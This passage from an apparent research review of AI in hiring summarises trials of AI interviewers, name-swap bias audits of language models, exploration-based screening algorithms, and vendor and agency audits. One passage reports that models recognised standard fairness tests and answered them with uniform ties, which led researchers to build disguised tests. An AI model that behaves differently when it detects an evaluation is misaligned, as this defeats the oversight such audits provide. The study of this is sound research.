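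The evidence on fairness comes from a survey that 14 per cent of invited applicants completed. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3 per cent said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a recruiter. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but only 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the recruiter group reported such discrimination. The two groups rated the overall fairness of the interview similarly. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI, perhaps partly because it was available at any hour.

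Jabarian cites the halved figure in *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his own business school, Chicago Booth, as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other studies. The survey is better evidence of how applicants felt than of whom the recruiters selected. The main results do not give separate offer rates for women and men, so readers cannot calculate an impact ratio from them. The recruitment firm had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

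### An AI interview before the shortlist

A technology firm may receive thousands of applications for one job, many with very similar résumés. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (earlier titled *Better Together*), Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interview designed for this situation. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes, covers each skill the job requires and includes a short coding task. The AI then writes a report rating the applicant on each skill.

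Their first experiment involved 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them into two pools. Recruiters drew up shortlists for both pools using each applicant's résumé and an automatic résumé score, but for one pool they also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which pool they came from. With the report, 46 per cent of finalists passed, compared with 29 per cent without it. This pass rate is close to what employers call hiring yield. The 17-point difference has a wide margin of error, ranging from about 1 point to 34.

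In the second experiment, the AI interview was part of the application for a junior programming post. The researchers randomly invited 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants to take the interview and sent the rest straight to recruiters. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists passed in the group with AI interviews and 12 in the other, a gap that chance could produce about 15 per cent of the time. Results were better with AI interviews in both experiments, which is more convincing than either result alone, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

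The AI's report seems to have helped because résumés were a poor guide to skill. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent programmer who checked 60 interviews agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's skill ratings. In the first experiment, recruiters with the report chose finalists with lower résumé scores but stronger demonstrated skills. Ranking applicants by the AI's score instead of the résumé score tended to favour people with less experience. Those who gained most averaged 2.7 years of experience, while those who lost most averaged 5.6. Better information can therefore raise yield and give a chance to people whose résumés would have held them back.

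However, three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored those who didn't. The dropout rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. The 6,403 people who completed the interview spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours on it, competing for 35 places in the final round. Aka and colleagues say that AI interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants.

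The researchers also suggest that finishing the interview is a sign of motivation. Five months later, 21 per cent of those who had completed the interview and failed reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not completed it. But the same pattern would appear if people with little free time, such as parents or those with two jobs, skipped the interview and also searched less. For them, a long compulsory interview would be a barrier unrelated to ability. The researchers did not observe how well anyone performed once hired. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

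### Recorded interviews and the people who give up

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, looked more closely at who drops out. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States (programmer, web designer and content creator) and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to one of three next steps: clicking a link to confirm their interest, a live online interview, or a recorded interview in which they answered questions with no interviewer present.

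| Next step | Applicants invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Recorded interviews also deterred strong applicants. Among people with a college degree, 41 per cent completed the recorded interview, while 67 per cent completed the live one. Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. No similar gap appeared by race.

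AI assessment was not the main reason applicants gave up on recorded interviews. The platform told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that a person would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 606 people in relevant occupations, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair. They also expected stiffer competition because they assumed firms invite more candidates to them.

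The researchers then had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters assess the 1,019 completed interviews. The tool, trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated, read only transcripts. It scored women and applicants from under-represented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic Americans, higher than the recruiters did. On shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants over 7 points higher.

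The AI's scores were also generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' careers as the recruiters' scores. A year later, the researchers used LinkedIn profiles to check whether applicants had a new job or role, whether those previously unemployed had found work, and how senior their positions were. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced their scores for later answers. The AI's scores showed much less of either pattern.

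However, these outcomes depend on other employers' choices and do not measure how well anyone worked. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used this interview platform at the time, so some applicants may have found jobs partly because it also scored them highly at other firms. That would make its scores look more accurate than they are.

Based on the reported figures, about 37 of every 100 women invited to a recorded interview would complete it, compared with about 42 of every 100 men. An employer who compared selection rates only among people who finished would see the AI favouring women but miss that a larger share of women than men had already dropped out.

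### Efficiency and fairness in the same trials

The next table separates what each trial measured from what it left unobserved.

| Trial | Efficiency | Fairness | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | More offers, starts and one-month stays; no faster hiring | Fewer reports of gender discrimination | Long-term retention |
| Aka and colleagues | More finalists passed the last interview | Less experienced applicants gained; women dropped out slightly more | Job performance |
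| Avery and colleagues | AI scores predicted careers better; many applicants gave up | More women and minorities on AI shortlists; women completed fewer interviews | Job performance |

These results count against the view that efficiency and fairness must conflict. The AI assessment in Avery and colleagues' trial predicted applicants' later careers better than the recruiters did, and it produced more diverse shortlists. These employers had slack, in the earlier models' terms, because their existing methods were missing good applicants.

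The trials provide less evidence about what happens when a firm pursues a target hard. The voice agent Jabarian and Henkel describe followed an interview guide and was not repeatedly adjusted to raise the number of offers. The scoring tool in Avery and colleagues' trial was trained on experts' ratings of interviews and had no hiring target from the advertised jobs to maximise. The trials did not test a system trained on a firm's past hires and used to reject most applicants, which would be under much more pressure to meet a target.

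AI does not always produce the fairer list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. An AI system there recommends candidates, and recruiters can look at its list or go straight to their own search. Lists that recruiters drew up alone were fairer by gender than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Still, the finding suggests that the result of the American trial, where the AI tool selected more women than humans did, may not apply elsewhere.

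### How a matched-résumé test works

When a firm shortlists fewer people from one group, the applicants may differ in experience or education as well as in race or gender. To rule out differences in qualifications, a researcher can run a matched-résumé test, submitting the same résumé under two different names. Any consistent difference in the replies must then come from the name.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the matched-résumé test famous in 2004 by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a larger test, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about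 2 percentage points.

A language model can judge thousands of such pairs quickly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as hiring managers and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. They made four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model.

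Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, there were 1,396 of these. The model accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The race gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 per cent,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would divide about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side, and chance would rarely take either side above 735.

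### A bias that changed direction

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models to favour White-sounding names. Among the other 13, all from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine gaps were small enough that they may have appeared by chance because so many models were tested.

| Model | Race gap in percentage points | Favoured names |
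|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 | White-sounding |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.61 | Black-sounding |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.01 | Black-sounding |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.16 | No clear difference |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black-sounding |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.14 | No clear difference |

The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear difference.

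Gao and colleagues think the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust how a finished model behaves. This is plausible, since developers have worked to remove bias against minorities and may have overcorrected, but the study did not test it. The claimed reversal between generations also relies on a single model from 2023. Release date cannot fully explain the gaps, because Meta released the two Llama models within four months of each other and their gaps are very different.

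Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule, the usual legal rule of thumb, under which the impact ratio should be at least 0.8. If a model accepted 50 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of another, the ratio would be 0.94. A 3-point gap could still affect thousands of people if many employers used the same model.

An average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. By the same arithmetic, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and about 1,460 the White-sounding one. Most of the differences cancelled out in the average, but in each one an applicant passed or failed for a reason unrelated to the job. A model with no average gap could still make many such decisions.

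### Pass or fail, a score, or a comparison

The way a model is asked to judge résumés affects what a test can detect. For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, then made versions that lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra desirable ones. They had four language models judge the resulting 210 résumés in six ways, including a shortlist decision, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison of two résumés and a ranking of four.

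Scores were most sensitive to changes in qualifications. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three desirable ones. But when the same model was asked to shortlist or reject the applicant, it shortlisted every version every time. A name test in that format would have found no bias, because even changes in qualifications didn't affect the answer.

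In comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the weaker applicant was more likely to win just by being listed second. An employer who used comparisons would need to run each pair in both orders and check whether the answers agreed.

Roy and colleagues also added names to the résumés, including surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have historically faced severe discrimination. They found no significant effect on average scores or shortlisting, and a parallel test with American surnames found little or no bias. But individual scores sometimes differed sharply. One model gave the same weakened résumé for a surgeon's post 30 points under the name "Rahul Damor", which has a Scheduled Tribe or Caste surname, and 70 under "Rahul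 Tiwari". Other large differences favoured the disadvantaged group. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and a search through thousands of scores will turn up some extremes. Even if such errors balance out across groups, an applicant who is scored too low is still disadvantaged.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether changing only the format of an audit could reverse a finding of bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five current models.

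Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black-sounding and White-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.5 points in favor of one group to 0.2 points in favor of the other. Gaps as large as most of those Gao and colleagues measured are therefore unlikely in this test. However, the two studies used mostly different models. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 base profiles for each field, so their results may not hold for a wider range of résumés.

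Being listed first raised a candidate by an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This was about twice the largest difference between applicant groups, although the two effects could be equal. In Roy and colleagues' comparisons, the later candidate had the advantage instead, so an employer cannot correct for position without testing its own model and prompt.

The models also recognised the standard test, in which they ranked four résumés that were identical except for the names. They declared a tie every time. When the researchers showed them these requests in a separate session and asked what they were for, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied résumés that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a tie between identical résumés does not show how a model treats names when real applicants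 differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built disguised tests in which qualifications varied too, with each racial group appearing equally often at every level of quality. Only 2 per cent of the models' unprompted answers identified these as fairness tests.

Even careful researchers can produce a false result. In one check by Vohra and Ravikiran, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then noticed that the Black-sounding names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

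### What passing a name test establishes

Passing a well-designed name test is useful evidence of equal treatment. It shows that, for a particular model, set of instructions and type of résumé, changing the name does not shift the average result by more than the margin of error. The result is convincing only if researchers also show that the test could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding biases of different sizes to some of their data. Their method measured a large added bias almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest ones.

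The result applies only to the decision tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 1 and 2.8 per cent. One of the five was a DeepSeek model. A DeepSeek model, possibly a different version, had favoured women for phone interviews in Gao and colleagues' test. An employer that used one system for both tasks could shortlist women at least as often as men and still offer them lower salaries.

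Part of the salary gap came from wording. Keita and colleagues described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive", because real résumés and references often differ in this way. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimates for men in some models but not others. A test that changes only the name would miss the effect of the descriptions. Names also give little indication of disability, although field experiments with human employers have found discrimination against disabled applicants at least as severe as that against ethnic minorities.

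A more basic limit is that matched résumés are identical by design apart from the name, so the test misses disparities that come from other differences between real applicants. Suppose a program rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and accepts everyone else. Changing the name on a résumé would never change its decision, so it would pass any name test. If 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men among the applicants have had such a break, the program accepts 70 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Whether the program is unfair depends on whether career breaks predict job performance, which a name test does not measure.

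A program trained on a firm's past hires may reproduce an old preference for men without using names, by favoring the schools, hobbies and unbroken careers that were common among past male hires. To find out, the firm would have to examine which of its real applicants the program selects and how those people perform.

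## Records of hiring algorithms: who is selected when yield is the target

Researchers can also study hiring algorithms without a trial, by working out whom an algorithm would have chosen from old applications. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, did this with records of 88,666 applications to one large American company. They built two algorithms with the same target, hiring yield. By their estimates, both picked people the company was far more likely to hire than those its recruiters had picked, but one would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among the interviewees by more than half, while the other would have more than doubled it.

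### Two ways to pursue the same target

The company hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists, and about 200 people apply for a typical opening. Recruiters reject 95 per cent of applicants based on the online application alone. The company hires about one in ten of the people it interviews.

The researchers trained both algorithms on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. Each month, each algorithm picked as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed.

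The first algorithm relies on prediction alone. From an applicant's education, work history, race, gender and other details, it estimates p, the chance that the company would hire her if it interviewed her. Its selection formula is simply

score = p,

and the highest scores get the interviews. As far as Li and colleagues could establish, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way.

The second algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

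score = p + 1.96 × B.

B is larger for applicants who differ from the people whose interview results the algorithm already has. The formula is B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)), where x lists the applicant's traits, x̄ lists the average of each trait, and V sums the variation among past interviewees. Statisticians use 1.96 to construct a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest estimate of the applicant's chance that is consistent with the data. Interviewing an unfamiliar kind of applicant gives the company information it can use in later choices. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on current knowledge.

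Suppose the bonus depends only on whether someone attended a community college, and that 200 of 1,000 past interviewees did. Ben attended one, but Anna did not.

| Applicant | Predicted chance of hire | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Anna gets the interview if the company ranks applicants by prediction alone, but Ben gets it if the bonus is added. The bonus shrinks as results come in. If the company interviews 200 more people from community colleges and still hires a quarter of them, Anna's bonus becomes 0.04 and Ben's becomes 0.08, so Anna would lead by 0.34 to 0.33. If it hires more than a quarter, Ben's predicted chance goes up and he depends less on the bonus.

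### Who got the interviews

| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Share of women | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Prediction plus bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Prediction alone tripled the yield and reduced racial diversity, though it selected more women than the recruiters had. With the bonus, yield improved, as did both racial and gender diversity. Both versions targeted yield, so that target cannot by itself explain the loss of Black and Hispanic interviewees. An algorithm that only exploits what it has already learned will tend to favour groups with a long record of success at the firm, and fewer than 5 per cent of the people this company hired were Black or Hispanic. The bonus offset this without any instruction about diversity, because Black and Hispanic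 applicants were rarer in the data and tended to have rarer backgrounds.

More diversity does not guarantee equal treatment. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of the applicants. By these figures, recruiters selected them at about 0.7 times the rate for everyone else, and the prediction-only version at about 0.3 times. The version with the bonus selected them at more than twice the rate for everyone else, which would fail the four-fifths rule in the other direction. The share of Asian interviewees fell from 57 to 43 per cent.

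The researchers also hid race, ethnicity and gender from the version with the bonus. Black and Hispanic applicants then received 14 per cent of the interviews, almost the same as their share of applicants, and yield fell only slightly. But Asian applicants received 63 per cent of the interviews and White applicants 23 per cent, which gives White applicants an impact ratio of about 0.7. Neither version selected all groups at similar rates.

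The researchers tested a quota that required the prediction-only algorithm's selections to match the make-up of the applicants in every batch of 100. Estimated yield dropped to about 10 per cent. They think the batches caused this, since a quota may force a firm to take a weak candidate in one batch and pass over a strong one in the next. That is plausible, but the places for Black and Hispanic applicants can explain only a small part of the drop. Even if the company had hired nobody from those places, which were 13 per cent of the total, yield would have fallen by only about 4 points. The rest may come from fixing every group's share in every batch or from noise in the estimate.

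### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The algorithms often picked applicants whom the recruiters had turned down, so nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The researchers first compared the algorithms' scores with those of a model that imitated the recruiters' choices, using only applicants who had been interviewed. Where the prediction-only algorithm and the recruiter model disagreed, the company had hired 17 to 20 per cent of the algorithm's picks and 5 to 8 per cent of the recruiter model's. However, recruiters may have already screened out the worst applicants, and a comparison limited to interviewed applicants doesn't measure that contribution.

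The yields of 32 and 27 per cent come from a second method, which uses the results of interviewed applicants to estimate those of similar applicants who weren't interviewed. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants with business degrees and 100 with science degrees. Recruiters interviewed 50 of the business graduates, and the company hired 20. They interviewed 10 of the science graduates, and the company hired 2. Counting only the interviewed applicants gives 22 hires from 60 interviews, or 37 per cent. But each business interviewee represents 2 of the algorithm's picks and each science interviewee represents 10, so the better estimate is (20 × 2 + 2 × 10) ÷ 200, or 30 per cent.

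This works only if recruiters had no extra knowledge that helped them pick the better science graduates. They had little chance to gain any, because they never met the applicants and the software reduced most résumés to a standard form. They did see a few things that the algorithms did not, such as a university's name instead of its rank.

The third method tests directly whether recruiters could spot quality that the data missed. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot such quality, applicants who passed a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one, but they did not. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely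 to get the job. High scorers under the version with the bonus were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers under prediction alone were less likely to be.

All three methods indicate that the recruiters could have chosen much better, but they do not establish which algorithm had the higher yield. The 5-point gap may be yield lost to exploring, but when the researchers followed the two algorithms over time, the estimates were too noisy to tell them apart.

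The evidence that exploration improves later selections through learning is weaker. The algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and neither visibly improved over the 16 months. The researchers therefore ran simulations in which one group's chances of being hired rose during 2018. When that group was Black applicants, the algorithm with the exploration bonus detected the change much sooner than the one that relied on prediction alone. When the researchers instead simulated a fall in minority applicants' chances, the algorithm with the bonus soon selected far fewer of them. The gain in diversity showed no sign of fading in the real records, but the simulations suggest that it may last only if minority applicants keep doing well in interviews.

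### Why yield is a proxy too

Hiring yield depends on interviewers' tastes and on whether candidates accept offers. If interviewers undervalue quiet candidates, an algorithm that learned to send them only talkative ones would raise the yield and save many hours of interviews, but the company might not end up with better staff.

A model that predicts hires can also rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one who is less likely to accept an offer. For example, an outstanding applicant with a 90 per cent chance of an offer and a 20 per cent chance of accepting it scores 0.18, while an ordinary one with chances of 40 and 80 per cent scores 0.32. Li and colleagues checked for this by training new versions of their models to predict offers instead of hires. The pattern was the same, with Black and Hispanic applicants making up less than 2 per cent of interviewees under prediction alone and about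 15 per cent with the bonus.

The researchers could do much less to account for the interviewers' tastes, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. Among those 296, people with higher scores from the algorithms tended to be somewhat more likely to get top ratings, while those whom recruiters were most likely to interview did slightly worse. The researchers warn that results from such a small, selected group can be misleading. The study gives good evidence that this company could have raised both its yield and the diversity of its interviewees, but only weak evidence that it would have hired better workers.

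### A vendor whose pooled figures pass

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from the vendor pymetrics that link each person's applications across employers using its software, which a single firm's records cannot do. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask for confidential information to be removed before publication but could not veto the research.

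Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from random profiles in its database. The target is therefore resemblance to current employees. Applicants whose results look more like those of the employees than like the random profiles score above 0.5 and get a recommendation. This happened with 58 per cent of applications. Employers typically reject the rest without a person reviewing them.

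The vendor also tries to correct each model for bias before using it. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process included a constraint against adverse impact. Adverse impact means failing the four-fifths rule with a gap too large to be explained by chance.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White applicants, 56.8 per cent from Hispanic, 53.3 per cent from Asian and 52.5 per cent from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. Its own researchers had published a similar result. But people apply for particular jobs, and a good average can conceal a bad one, as in this invented example:

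| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 222 of 400 | 0.93 |

The analyst model fails the rule, but the pooled figures pass it. If group B had been selected for the analyst job at group A's rate, 18 more of its applicants would have gone forward, and equal treatment in warehouse hiring doesn't help them. The pooled figures can pass without the warehouse model favouring group B, as long as it treats the groups equally and the warehouse job attracts plenty of applications from B.

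Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one at a time and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 per cent. The figure was 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants and 0.5 per cent for White applicants. Because some of the affected positions were popular, the affected positions together received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

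Some of the hundreds of positions tested would fail by chance, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6 per cent. The true number of affected positions could also be higher, because only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race and many positions had too few reports to test.

It is unclear why the vendor's correction did not prevent these gaps. One possibility is that a model can treat groups equally among the people used to check it but unequally among applicants for a particular job. The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and they had no records of whom these employers chose before they bought the software. The study therefore shows that disparities existed under this target, but not that the target made hiring less fair.

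### Rejection from every position

People who applied to several employers through pymetrics were not always judged independently by each one. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days, and every model that scored them in that time used the same results. Some employers also shared a model, so a low score at one guaranteed the same score at another. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company.

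The researchers compared real applicants with a baseline in which every decision is independent. For someone who applies to three positions, the baseline is how often three randomly chosen people, one applying to each position, would all be rejected. The models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so a rough baseline for four applications is 0.418 to the fourth power, or about 3 per cent. The actual figure was 10 per cent. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was above it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, or about 21 people, were rejected for all ten.

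The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 past applicants on 495 models, and at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions that people with similar applications had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

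Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to reliance on one vendor. They cite the matched-résumé test by Kline, Rose and Walters, where the share of applicants who failed everywhere was close to the independent baseline. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. If some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same ones. The pymetrics records contain no outside measure of ability, so they cannot show how much of the excess comes from shared software and how much from real differences between applicants.

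### Do shared algorithms leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared algorithms don't necessarily shut more people out of work. Suppose three people want two jobs, and both firms use the same ranking: Ada, then Bo, then Cy. The first firm hires Ada, so the second hires Bo, even though the first rejected Bo using the same ranking. One person is left without a job, as would happen if the firms used different rankings. If nobody knows the rankings in advance, Cy's chance of being left out is one in three under either system.

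Shared algorithms need not raise unemployment. If employers fill all their vacancies from the people pymetrics recommends, the number of people in work need not change. Hedden and Raghavan model final hiring instead of screening, reasoning that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

Critics fear that hiring algorithms will make the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. The pymetrics games are a partial counterexample, since a capable person who played badly one afternoon would carry those results into every application for the next 330 days. If someone else got the job she would have had, the same number of people would be hired, but the mistake would still be unfair to her.

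Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more compelling, that a shared algorithm explores too little. If it wrongly stops choosing the better of two options after a few bad results, nobody tries that option again. Suppose the chance of this mistake is 20 per cent. With three separate algorithms, the chance that all of them make it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1 per cent. If one keeps choosing the better option, the results can reveal the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for algorithms that never explore on purpose.

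The damage is limited in hiring because two firms cannot employ the same person, so most must go further down the list. In simulations with that restriction, separate algorithms still did better than one shared algorithm of similar quality. A shared algorithm that pooled all the separate information beforehand did better still, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one in practice. They also doubt that users would accept a shared system that explores, since the drawbacks fall on today's employer while later ones get the benefit. That obstacle is smaller for a single large company like the one Li and colleagues studied, because the company itself would benefit from what it learned.

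### A public agency with equal totals

Pooling can hide gaps inside a single organisation too. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, enter them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

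Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of job looked less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
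| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no clear difference for jobs paying under €15,000. The gap was widest among people aged 46 to 55, at 10.4 per cent for women and 13.3 per cent for men. Women also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors, so working in different fields did not fully explain the pay gap.

The most extreme finding is that the records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and the agency keeps no record of when they do so.

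Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose the matches, but a candidate may have told the agency that she wanted part-time work. The data also omit skills and experience, so the audit cannot compare equally qualified women and men. The audit does suggest education as one indirect cause. Women were the majority in several of the more educated groups, and candidates with higher education had shortlisting rates about 40 per cent below those of secondary-school graduates, perhaps because analysts or employers considered them overqualified.

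The audit also cannot separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices, because TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks people. The audit does not identify a numerical target that anyone was trying to raise, either. It is therefore weak evidence about crowding out, but good evidence that an agency could report equal totals for women and men while large gaps persisted in better-paid work.

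The result also depends on the year. In 2017 women's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points below men's, and in 2022 it was 1.3 points below. But the overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points, so an agency that tracked only the gap would overstate its progress.

### What job performance data would add

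None of these records can show that an algorithm found better workers. Zhao and Wei write in their review that better results on a company's past records are evidence about the task in those records, but don't prove that hiring or job performance improved.

The same gap makes it hard to judge whether qualified people are treated fairly, since selection rates do not show how many people in each group could do the job. Unequal rates are enough to justify an investigation, and American law allows one to begin without proof that the rejected applicants were qualified. Repeated rejection is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect several correct judgements or one mistake passed on to many employers.

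Collecting performance ratings for everyone a firm hires would solve only part of the problem, because the people it turned away would still have none. The random assignment of recruiters that Li and colleagues used offers a way to learn about some of them. A firm could look at borderline applicants who were hired after a lenient recruiter let them through, and check whether those the algorithm scored low did worse in the job. This would require many more than 296 ratings, and the ratings would have to be free of bias.

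## Four cases: a recruiting tool, a grading algorithm, a school run on software and a bias-audit law

Researchers can run trials or study company records only where an organisation gives them access. Much of what the public knows about narrow targets comes instead from journalists, regulators and auditors who investigated a system after people had complained about it or abandoned it.

### Amazon's résumé scorer

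In 2014, Amazon began building software to automate its search for job candidates. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five candidates. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

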